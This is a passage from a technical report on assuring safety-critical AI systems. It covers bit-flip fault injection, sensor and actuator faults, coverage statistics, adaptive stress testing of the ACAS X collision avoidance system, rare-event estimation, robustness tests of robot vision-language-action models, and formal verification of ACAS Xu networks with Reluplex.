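Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For a weight of 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 126 into 254, which makes the value 2¹²⁷. Other flips do much less:

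| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

A range check can catch the largest of these errors. Engineers run the network on normal data, record the largest value each layer produces, and set a limit slightly above it. If the limit is 50 and the corrupted weight multiplies an input of 0.3, the result is about 5 × 10³⁷, and the check replaces it with zero or the limit. The correct result is lost, but the network can usually tolerate one missing value among thousands.

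The range check does not detect 0.50000006, which changes the same product by only about 0.00000002. Such a small error is usually harmless, because it can change the detector's answer only if the score is almost exactly on the threshold. Medium-sized errors are more of a concern, because −0.5 and 0.75 are normal values for a weight and a range check usually can't detect them. Their effect depends on where the weight is in the network.

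*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) examines range checks as protection against hardware faults. It distinguishes bit flips in stored weights from flips in intermediate results, which the network recalculates for each image. A flipped weight can affect every image until the computer reloads it. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to find and repair errors, handles single flips but typically can't correct several in the same piece of data.

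Most fault-injection campaigns flip one bit at a time. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) justifies this with an estimated rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per day in each one-bit storage circuit in a high satellite orbit. With 10,000 such circuits and 10 milliseconds per image, the chance of one upset during an image is about 3 in 10 billion, and two would be far rarer. But a single fault in a chip's logic can change several bits of a result. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a detailed simulation of a graphics processor in which single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Tests that flip only one bit may therefore overstate how well a system tolerates faults.

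### Bit flips in robot models

Many robots store weights as 8-bit whole numbers to save memory. Flipping one bit can then change the stored number by at most 128 steps, so it can't produce a value like 10³⁸. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, flipped 300 random bits in an 8-bit version of OpenVLA. In simulation, the model completed 80% of its tasks, compared with 88% without the flips, and five repeats of the test averaged 90%. On a real arm with another model, changes equivalent to 100 random flips led to 16 successes in 20 trials, compared with 14 without them, a difference well within chance.

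These results suggest that most random flips do little harm, but they can't rule out a few very harmful bits. A model with seven billion 8-bit weights has 56 billion bits. If 100 of them were very harmful, 300 random flips would have about a one in two million chance of hitting one. Gao and colleagues found that a small number of deliberately chosen flips did far more damage than hundreds of random ones.

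Engineers can search for critical bits instead of injecting faults at random. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose both which bits to flip and when to flip them in driver-assistance networks. They found almost 30 times as many hazardous faults as the best existing method. This kind of search shows which weights to protect, but it can't provide a failure rate. Random injection is better for estimating the rate because radiation flips bits at random.

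Some parts of a system also tolerate errors much better than others. Xie and colleagues injected errors into an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A language model plans the agent's steps, and a smaller network chooses each action. The planner's success collapsed when about 2 in 100 million bits were wrong, whereas the smaller network kept working until about 1 in 10,000 were. One wrong plan misdirects hundreds of actions, while the smaller network can correct a bad action at the next step. The planner is also more sensitive because a single large error can distort how it rescales its internal values. The team's range check added only 0.1% to the chip's power use. However, these tests were in a game, and a factory robot arm may not be able to undo one bad movement.

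A system has less chance to correct errors that occur close to the final command. *VAP* (2024) reports that in simulated drones, faults in the modules that build a map and check for collisions caused at most 3.6% of missions to fail. On average, faults in later modules caused missions to fail more than twice as often as faults in these modules.

### Late and lost messages

A correct output can be dangerous if it arrives late. If it arrives 0.2 seconds after the camera took the image, an aircraft on approach at 70 metres per second has moved 14 metres, and a robot arm moving at half a metre per second has moved 10 centimetres. Engineers inject delays of different lengths to find out how much delay the system can tolerate.

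The pattern of lost messages matters as well as the number. Suppose a camera sends 30 images a second and loses 10% of them over one minute. If it loses every tenth image, the detector receives images at most 0.07 seconds apart, but if it loses all 180 in a row, the detector receives nothing new for six seconds. A campaign should include both patterns, along with duplicate messages and messages in the wrong order.

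Most systems put a counter and the time on each message so that the receiver can reject old data. Neither helps if a camera's image sensor freezes while its transmitter keeps updating the counter and time. The receiver can detect this by comparing the pixels of successive images, because noise in a working sensor makes them differ slightly even when nothing moves.

Many computers also have a watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer if the program stops sending a regular signal. It detects a program that hangs but not one that keeps giving wrong answers on time. Such a watchdog would not have detected the 39 wrong answers that Memon and colleagues recorded.

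### Faults in motors and grippers

An actuator is a part that produces movement, such as a motor in a robot joint. It may stick, move too slowly, stop short of its target or fail to respond. If a joint stops two degrees short, the end of an 80-centimetre arm is nearly 3 centimetres from where it should be. A conventional program may report the error and stop, but a vision-language-action model may keep sending commands to the stuck joint or move other joints in unexpected ways to reach the object.

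Engineers can imitate a stuck joint in simulation by holding it at a fixed angle. On a real arm, they can block the command to one motor or add a physical load. The *FactoryNet* (2026) data set includes recordings of industrial arms after experimenters disabled the gripper, bolted weights to the arm or removed the box it was meant to pick up.

The strength of the fault affects whether the robot detects it. *FactoryBench* (2026), which uses similar recordings, reports that a rigid plastic block in the arm's path consistently triggered a protective stop, but a cardboard box did so only sometimes. If a manufacturer tested only with rigid blocks, the detection rate could be misleadingly high for collisions with softer objects, such as a human arm.

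For an AI that only advises the pilot, the relevant actuators belong to the aircraft. A collision adviser may recommend a climb without detecting that the aircraft has lost engine power and can't climb fast enough. Engineers should therefore inject such faults into the simulated aircraft and check whether the next advice accounts for the aircraft's slower response.

### Simulation, the real computer and the physical machine

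Engineers can inject the same fault at three stages of development: in pure simulation, in hardware-in-the-loop testing, and on the finished machine. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real computer to simulated surroundings. For a runway detector, a simulator creates camera images and sends them to the aircraft's computer through the usual connection. The computer returns the runway's position, the simulator moves the aircraft accordingly, and the next image shows the result.

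| Test setting | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of faults, including ones that would wreck the machine | The faults, sensors and surroundings may be unrealistic |
| Real computer with simulated surroundings | Timing, memory faults, restarts and alarms | It usually runs in real time, with artificial sensor signals |
| Physical machine | Friction, contact forces and real sensors | Few tests are affordable, and some are dangerous |

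Testing on the real computer is particularly useful for measuring response times. Suppose a robot's hand is 30 centimetres from a person and moving towards them at 1 metre per second. The system has at most 0.3 seconds to detect a fault and stop the arm. If detection takes 0.1 seconds and the message to the brake takes 0.05, the brake has 0.15 seconds to stop the arm. Engineers repeat the test with the computer under its heaviest load, when detection is likely to be slowest.

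*Glitch in the Sky* (2026) tests the PX4 autopilot with both simulated faults and disturbances to a real microcontroller of the kind that runs the autopilot. Fault rates measured in one setting may not apply in another. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that faults arise differently in reprogrammable prototype chips than in finished AI chips, so the rates can't be carried over directly. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) explains that injecting faults into software helps to find sensitive parts of a program, but injecting them into a detailed model of the processor can reach more of the hardware.

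In the camera tests with π0.5, wrist-camera faults were the most serious both in simulation and on the real arm. Frozen images pushed the arm closer to its joint limits in simulation, but did not do so consistently on the real arm. The robot and the task also differed, and ten trials are too few for a precise estimate, since nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60 to 98%.

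### How many injections are enough

Engineers summarise a campaign with the fault-detection coverage:

coverage = dangerous faults detected / all dangerous faults injected

If dangerous faults occur at 10⁻⁵ per hour and the system detects 99% of them, undetected ones occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the system detects 99.9%, that rate falls to 10⁻⁸ per hour. ISO 13849-1 calls the detected share "diagnostic coverage" and rates 99% or more as high.

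A system with 99.9% coverage misses one dangerous fault in 1,000. To support this claim with 95% confidence, a test must inject about 3,000 dangerous faults with none missed, or about 4,700 if the test plan allows one miss. The first figure comes from the formula for functions that act on demand (n ≈ 3.0 / p, with p = 0.001). Harmless faults do not count. In a simulation of 100,000 random faults per scenario, *Safe-NEureka* (2026) found that redundant circuits reduced the share of faults that corrupted an AI accelerator's memory by about 96%, to between 0.20 and 0.25%. This implies a share of roughly 5 or 6% without the extra circuits. At that rate, a campaign on such a chip would need about 55,000 random injections to produce 3,000 harmful ones, which would take 38 days at one minute each.

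Dividing by all injections can overstate coverage. With the same figures, that calculation suggests that the protected chip handles almost 99.8% of faults, but the chip prevents only about 96% of the harmful outcomes.

*TreeFI* (2026) describes a sampling method that takes account of the values stored in the network and needs up to 72 times fewer injections than an older sampling method. On a network small enough for every fault in the study's scope to be injected, its estimates were also more accurate.

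A coverage figure holds only for the mix of faults in the sample. Suppose a monitor detects every black image but only 95% of frozen ones. If 1% of the injected faults are frozen images, its true coverage for that mix is 99.95%. A test with 3,000 faults would include 30 frozen images, and the monitor would have about a one in five chance of detecting them all. If a poor connector later makes frozen images 20% of the faults in service, coverage drops to 99% and the monitor misses 20 times as many faults. Engineers should therefore report coverage separately for each type of fault. The injections also have to be independent, which they would not be if all 3,000 were made at the same moment of the same task.

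### Failures with nothing broken

A fault-injection campaign can test only the faults that someone thought to include. Khan and colleagues compiled their list from published accounts of sensor faults, so it can't include a type that nobody had described. Even a familiar fault may have an unexpected effect. Engineers had known about radiation-induced bit flips for decades, yet the weakness in the A320's computers became public only after an incident in service.

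AI can also fail when every component works, as when a runway detector misses the runway in low sun. If the detector misses the runway both in the fault-free run and after an injected fault, the two outputs match and the campaign records "no effect". Engineers therefore have to check the fault-free output against the correct answer before using it as the baseline. In the trials by Gao and colleagues on a real robot arm, 6 of the 20 runs failed without any injected fault.

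## Searching simulations for rare and unforeseen failures

A system can fail even when no part of it is broken, because ordinary events can combine badly. For example, two aircraft might turn towards each other just after a collision avoidance system has told one of them to climb. Engineers search for such combinations in closed-loop simulation, where a crash causes no harm and uses only computing time.

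The simplest way is random simulation, also called the Monte Carlo method. A program draws positions, weather and manoeuvres at the frequencies seen in service, runs each case and counts the failures. Most of the effort goes into runs without a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites a set of 75 million simulated encounters in which the chance of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X was 3.6 in 10,000, or about one in 2,800 encounters. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A cause behind only one in 1,000 of these near collisions would turn up about once in 2.8 million encounters.

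Measuring a failure rate takes even longer. An estimate based on k observed failures has a typical relative error of about 1/√k, so an error of 10% requires 100 failures. If a system fails once in 10 million encounters, observing 100 failures takes about a billion runs, or about 32 years on a computer that runs one per second.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to make the system fail in simulation. The program controls disturbances that would otherwise be random, such as the wind or the other pilot's manoeuvres. It searches for the most likely route to a failure, because an unlikely one nearly always exists. For example, no collision-avoidance system can prevent a crash if a pilot dives at another aircraft at the last second.

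1. The simulator starts an encounter from a fixed position.
2. At each time step, the agent chooses a disturbance and the system under test responds.
3. The agent's reward for that step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so improbable disturbances cost it more.
4. If the encounter ends in a failure, the agent earns a large bonus. Otherwise it loses points according to the miss distance, which is how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.
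5. The agent adjusts its choices and tries again, often thousands of times. The program then returns the route with the highest total.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent favours routes that are likely as a whole. Suppose one route to a collision has ten disturbances, each with a probability of 0.5. Its total is 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.9, for a probability of about one in 1,000. Another route has nine such disturbances and one with a probability of 0.001. Its total is −13.1, for a probability of about two in a million, so the agent favours the first route.

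For ACAS X, the team had only a compiled program that did not reveal its internal state, so the agent chose seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, which let the agent return to a promising moment by replaying them. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives another reason for using seeds, which is that directly controlling each of the simulator's sensor, aircraft and pilot models would be complicated.

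The agent stored the seeds it had tried as a branching tree. At each branching point it usually took the branch with the highest value of:

Q + c√(ln N / n)

Q is the average total reward from that branch so far, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The second term is large for rarely visited branches, which stops the agent from settling on the first good route it finds.

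### Near mid-air collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. In simulations with two aircraft, they drew the starting positions from a statistical model of American radar data. In those with three, they placed the aircraft on a circle, all heading for its centre. They also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older collision avoidance system, and rewarded the agent searching for failures when one system failed and the other did not.

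| Search | Starting situations | Near mid-air collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | In 18 situations |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | In 25 situations |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 routes, from 10 situations |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 routes, from 22 situations |

In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found no near mid-air collisions in the same computing time.

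Several failures came from the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the delay, so the pilot who had been told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advice. ACAS X usually resolved such cases unless the manoeuvre was very aggressive.

In simulations with three aircraft, the search found a weakness in how the systems coordinate. The systems exchange messages in pairs to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction on climb rate, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, and the teams for both systems were working on it.

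ACAS X is designed to alert later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts, but the comparison showed that this sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast. Earlier alerts would help in those encounters but would also disturb pilots in many harmless ones. Lee and colleagues judged the failures rare in operation and ACAS X much safer overall, with 17 to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS in large sets of simulated encounters.

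The simulation had noise-free sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so it could not reveal failures caused by a noisy radar or a pilot who ignored the advice. It also left out the traffic alerts that normally warn pilots before an advisory, which made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are.

### From finding failures to estimating their probability

The 18 near mid-air collisions in 100 encounters are not a failure rate for ACAS X, because the agent chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause trouble and the starting positions were already likely to lead to a conflict. Lee and colleagues give each route a probability density, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but this is only a rough guide to how likely routes are relative to each other. The total failure probability also includes all the similar routes that the search didn't return. Even if a search finds no failures, ruling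 them out would take a mathematical proof covering every input.

Importance sampling can estimate the probability without waiting for rare events to occur naturally. Engineers make dangerous disturbances more common in the simulation, then give each failure a weight to correct for this:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × sum of p(x) / q(x) over the runs that fail

Here n is the number of runs, p(x) is the probability of the disturbances x in service, and q(x) is their probability in the simulation.

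Suppose the other aircraft makes a sharp late turn in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the adviser fails in 20% of those encounters and no others. The true failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵, so random simulation would need 5 million runs to produce 100 failures. Engineers instead simulate the late turn in half of 1,000 runs, which produces about 100 failures. Each failure is weighted by the turn's true frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

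The method can give a badly wrong estimate if engineers concentrate on the wrong disturbance. Suppose the adviser also fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters without a late turn. The true probability of failure is then 12 × 10⁻⁵, but there is a 95% chance that the 500 runs without a late turn show no failure, which leaves the estimate at one-sixth of the true value. If one such failure does appear, its weight is about 2, which raises the estimate a hundredfold. A few failures with very large weights are therefore a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

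A program can also learn which disturbances to favour at each moment of a run. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that this kept the average error below 10%, with at most half the variance of the methods it was compared with. Halving the variance roughly halves the number of runs needed for the same precision.

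### Subset simulation

Subset simulation approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) credits it to Au and Beck, who published it in 2001. For a collision adviser, it could work like this:

1. Run 1,000 random encounters and sort them by miss distance. Suppose the closest 100 come within 6,000 feet.
2. Make small random changes to the disturbances in those 100 until there are 1,000 encounters that all come within 6,000 feet. A statistical rule accepts or rejects each change, so that likely encounters remain more common than unlikely ones.
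3. Take the closest tenth of the new set, which may come within 3,500 feet, and repeat.
4. Stop when at least a tenth of the latest set are failures.

The failure probability is the product of the shares. If five rounds each keep a tenth and 20% of the sixth set are failures, the probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. This takes about 6,000 runs, whereas random simulation would need 500,000 on average to produce one failure. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) uses the same scheme for power grids, with a fixed share below one half in each intermediate round.

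Encounters made by small changes resemble each other, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent ones. The method also needs a measure that falls steadily as failure approaches. Miss distance, for example, may not reflect conflicting messages between three aircraft, so the search can follow the wrong encounters. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for systems that can fail in several unrelated ways.

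Both methods depend on the probabilities that engineers put into the simulator. If engineers assume that late turns occur in 1 in 10,000 encounters but the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimate in the first example is ten times too low, and adding more runs won't correct it.

### Changing the scene around a robot

Tests of vision-language-action models usually change one thing at a time, such as the light or the camera position, and measure how many tasks the robot still completes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VLATest*, generated 18,604 simulated scenes for seven early models. The models did poorly even without difficult conditions, and on average picked up the right object in only 12.8% of scenes. The team then took the 1,434 scenes across four tasks that a model had passed and ran each again with random changes:

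- With the light between a twentieth and twenty times its normal brightness, the models passed 61.3% of them.
- With the camera moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 5 degrees about each axis, they passed 34.0%.

Some of that loss could be due to chance rather than the change, since a model that passed a scene by luck might fail it on a second attempt anyway. Other tests used complete sets of scenes. Average success at picking up an object fell from 12.8% to 3.3% with objects absent from the training data, and to about 8.6% with reworded instructions. Adding four other objects to an otherwise empty table cut average success from 17.3% to about 8%.

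Later models do far better on standard tasks but can be just as sensitive to a moved camera. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied seven kinds of change to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with an average calculated from the paper's results for ten models, several of them closely related.

| Change | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
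|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position | 28.5% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 30.5% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of instruction | 65.3% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 67.5% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 50.8% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 60.9% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

A wrist camera helped considerably. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one completed only 16.8% of tasks after the outside camera moved. Layout changes reduced task success most when they moved the target object, while extra objects had little effect on several models. Fei and colleagues concluded that the models had partly memorised where objects usually are.

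The results for wording are weak evidence that a model follows its instructions, because a model that ignores them would also pass any test of rewording. When the team removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the model tended to go for the original object. In a factory, such a model might put a bracket in the left-hand tray after a worker has asked for the right-hand tray, so testers also need instructions that change the task.

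By 2026, some models had closed much of the gap. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% across all LIBERO-Plus changes, including 96.2% with a new starting pose, although camera shifts and large rearrangements remained a problem. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model that completed 96.75% of the standard tasks completed 80.03% of 10,030 changed versions without extra training. But the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved, although it lost no more than 1.6 points to changes in light, background or noise.

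A high score on the standard tasks is a poor predictor of how well a model will perform when conditions change. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the best average under changed conditions (85.31%) ranked below several others on the unchanged tasks. The six models tested averaged 58.26% with camera changes and 60.35% with changes to the robot.

Real robot arms also fail more often when the camera is in a new position. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared an ordinary training method with one that teaches a model to choose the same action from different viewpoints. With camera positions from the training data, the ordinary method succeeded in 80 of 90 trials and the other in 79. With new positions, the ordinary method lifted headphones off a stand in only 5 of 30 trials and the other in 14.

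Changes also tend to occur together in practice, as when a technician moves both the camera and a lamp. Suppose a robot completes 90% of tasks normally and 60% after either change. If each change independently cuts success by a third, the robot should complete 40% of tasks after both. A result of 20% would mean that each change makes the other more harmful. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) describes a way to check for this by testing each model in 400 situations, under six changes separately and then under all six at once. *LIBERO-RIG* adds changes that most earlier tests left out, such as camera calibration errors and a different control rate, and covers nine models in 881,500 trials.

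A search program can look for harmful settings instead of testing a fixed list. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searches for many different simulated environments in which a given model fails, so that it does not keep finding the same weakness. It favours environments where the model occasionally succeeds, because those successes can serve as new training examples.

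Testers chose how large each change would be and how often it occurred, so none of these percentages is a failure rate in service. If a camera is out of place for 2% of working time and success then falls from 97% to 60%, overall success is still 96.3%. But the extra failures all occur while the camera is out of place, and they continue until someone notices.

### How far a simulation matches reality

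A simulated camera must produce images that affect the network in the same way as real ones. Torens and Gupta's poster, *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, describes SenSim2, a DLR simulator that can generate daylight, rain, snow and fog for camera-based landing. It can also generate signals from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Torens and Gupta want to use SenSim2 to create scenarios throughout the ODD and at its edges. The poster reports no comparison with real sensor data, which the simulator would need before its results could count as evidence.

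One way to make that comparison is to record real approaches and recreate them in simulation with the same position, sun and weather. Engineers can first compare the brightness, sharpness and noise of the two sets of images, then run the network on both and compare the results image by image, as they do for a compressed model. Suppose a runway detector finds the runway in 480 of 500 real images (96%) and 485 of the simulated copies (97%). These rates are close, but if the detector finds the runway in both images of only 470 pairs, it misses the runway in both images of just 5 pairs. The simulation has reproduced only 5 of the 20 real misses, so it is poorly suited to finding the others.

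For robots, researchers usually compare simulated and real success rates across several models and report the correlation between them. The correlation is 1 when plotting one rate against the other puts every model exactly on a rising straight line.

| Study | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld | Eight models, against a real-world ranking | 0.989 |
| MolmoSpaces | Picking tasks, against 752 real trials | 0.96 |
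| X2Real | General handling tasks | 0.96 |
| X2Real | All tasks | 0.84 |
| WorldComposer | Four models on three tasks | 0.91 |

*RoboWorld* (2026) used a neural network as the simulator and found that the correlation improved with more trials. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) had fewer real trials for opening and closing things, so those results are less certain. *X2Real* (2026) and *WorldComposer* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in simulation. In one X2Real task, the robot succeeded every time in reality but only 80% of the time in simulation. The gap was largest in precision tasks, where the robot could not correct an error by trying again.

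Simulated and real failure rates can be highly correlated and still differ. If three models fail in 40, 20 and 1% of real tasks and in 20, 10 and 0.5% of simulated ones, the correlation is 1, yet the simulator halves every failure rate. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found this kind of bias, but argues that the simulator is still useful for telling which of two models is better. That may be enough for a developer, but a safety assessor needs the actual rate. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that correlation can also be unstable when the models have similar success rates. Correlation does not directly check the models' ranking either, so *PolaRiS* (2025) adds a measure of ranking errors.

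Engineers can use a limited number of real trials to correct a simulator's bias:

estimated real success = success in all simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) in matched trials

Suppose a robot completes 90% of 1,000 simulated tasks. Engineers run 50 tasks both in simulation and in reality, and the robot completes 45 in simulation and 41 in reality, a difference of 8 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 82%, but the 50 matched trials limit its precision. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses this approach to combine matched trials on a real arm with extra simulated ones.

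All these comparisons concern failures that happen in a sizeable share of trials, so they provide almost no evidence that a simulator can predict a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours.

### Estimating what the tests have not shown

Even a faithful simulation may end before every kind of failure has appeared. The Good-Turing estimate uses the kinds that testers have seen exactly once:

chance that the next trial shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of trials

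If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 10,000 independent trials, the estimated chance that the next trial will show a new kind is 12 / 10,000, or 0.12%. Any of the 10,000 trials could have come last, and for 12 of them, the last trial would then have shown a kind of failure not seen before. *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator* gives the general formula, which also covers kinds seen any other number of times.

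A robot that performs 120 tasks an hour would meet a new kind of failure after about seven hours at this rate. The estimate doesn't measure how serious that failure would be. It is also uncertain, because repeating the same tests might easily produce 7 or 18 kinds of failure that appear only once. The estimate also depends on how testers sort failures. If they record every missed runway simply as "missed runway", no kind appears only once and the estimate is zero.

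Testers who watch the estimate and stop as soon as it looks good are likely to stop on a lucky streak. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide an upper limit that remains valid however often testers check it. The method resembles a bet that the chance of a new kind is below a limit u. The bettor starts with one unit, and each trial multiplies the stake by:

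1 + λ(u − z)

Here z is 1 if the trial shows a new kind of failure and 0 if not, and λ sets the size of the bet. In a simplified version, testers can stop with 95% confidence when the stake reaches 20. With u = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, this takes about 600 trials if no new kind of failure appears, and each new kind adds about 137 trials. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times.

Li and colleagues tried the method on recorded sessions of AI agents that write software, which contained 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Showing that the chance was far lower would take much longer tests.

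The Good-Turing estimate requires independent trials drawn from the conditions the system will meet in service. Failures found by adaptive stress testing cannot be used for this estimate, because the agent chose the conditions. Dependence between trials can also bias the estimate. *Forking* (2026) used the formula to predict how often new word combinations would appear in text, where each word depends on those around it. The predictions were 6 to 14% too low.

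If conditions change in a known way, testers can correct for it with the weights from importance sampling. Suppose poor light made up 1% of the 10,000 trials but will make up 20% of service. Three of the 12 kinds of failure seen once appeared in poor light, so each counts 20 times, while the other nine count about 0.8 times each. The estimate rises from 0.12% to 0.67%.

This works only for conditions that occurred in the tests. If no trial included snow, there are no snow failures to weight, and the old trials cannot show how many kinds of failure snow would cause. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, because past trials then carry no information about the next one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies similar reasoning to operating conditions that appeared in the data too rarely to support a reliable result,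 as well as those that never appeared. A developer could use it to learn that the data contain too little snow, but only if they contain some.

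## Mathematical proof for neural networks that advise pilots

A simulation runs one encounter at a time, so a failure may lie between two encounters that nobody ran. For a small enough network, engineers can close that gap with a mathematical proof of this form:

for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) satisfies the property P

The region of inputs to be checked might contain every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and less than a mile away, and the property to be proved might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict". Tests can't cover the whole region because it contains infinitely many inputs, so a verification tool searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. The tool may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time before establishing whether the property holds.

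### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, which can be anything from 0 to 2, and two rectified linear units (ReLUs), the usual kind of unit that replaces a negative result with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that takes the least computation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x runs from 0 to 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. This gives y an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2 and a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1. The claim is true, since y rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there, but these interval bounds cannot prove it because they allow values above 1.5.

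The bounds are loose because the method ignores the link between h₁ and h₂. It combines h₁ = 2, which requires x to be 2, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be 1 or less. Another layer makes matters worse. Suppose the network passes y to two more units and adds their results:

z = max(0, y) + max(0, 2 − y)

The true value of z is always 2, because y lies between 0 and 1. But the interval method uses a range of −1 to 2 for y, which gives 0 to 2 for one unit, 0 to 3 for the other, and therefore 0 to 5 for z. At each later layer, the method starts with ranges that are already too wide and again ignores the links between the values.

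Cutting the region into pieces tightens the bounds. For x from 0 to 1, the method shows that y is at most 1. For x from 1 to 1.5 and for x from 1.5 to 2, it shows that y is at most 1.5. These three quick calculations together prove the claim about y.

A tool can also treat each combination of units being on or off as a separate case. Here h₁ always equals x. If the other unit is off, y = x, which is at most 1. If it is on, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This method gives exact answers, but each extra unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

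### Reluplex and the ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a program that avoids most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve large sets of linear equations and inequalities:

1. Give each unit two variables, one for its value before the "max" step and one for its value after.
2. Look for a counterexample that satisfies all the linear equations and limits, and let the two variables disagree for the time being.
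3. Repair the pairs that disagree, one at a time.
4. Split a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs of the same pair.
5. Keep tightening the limits on each variable, which often shows that a unit must be on or off without a split.

Splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others. The worst cases can still take an extremely long time because the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

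The team checked ten properties on 45 early networks for ACAS Xu, the collision adviser for unmanned aircraft. With these networks, the system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
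| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two situations) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5. If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
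| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions | 1 each | Proved | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |

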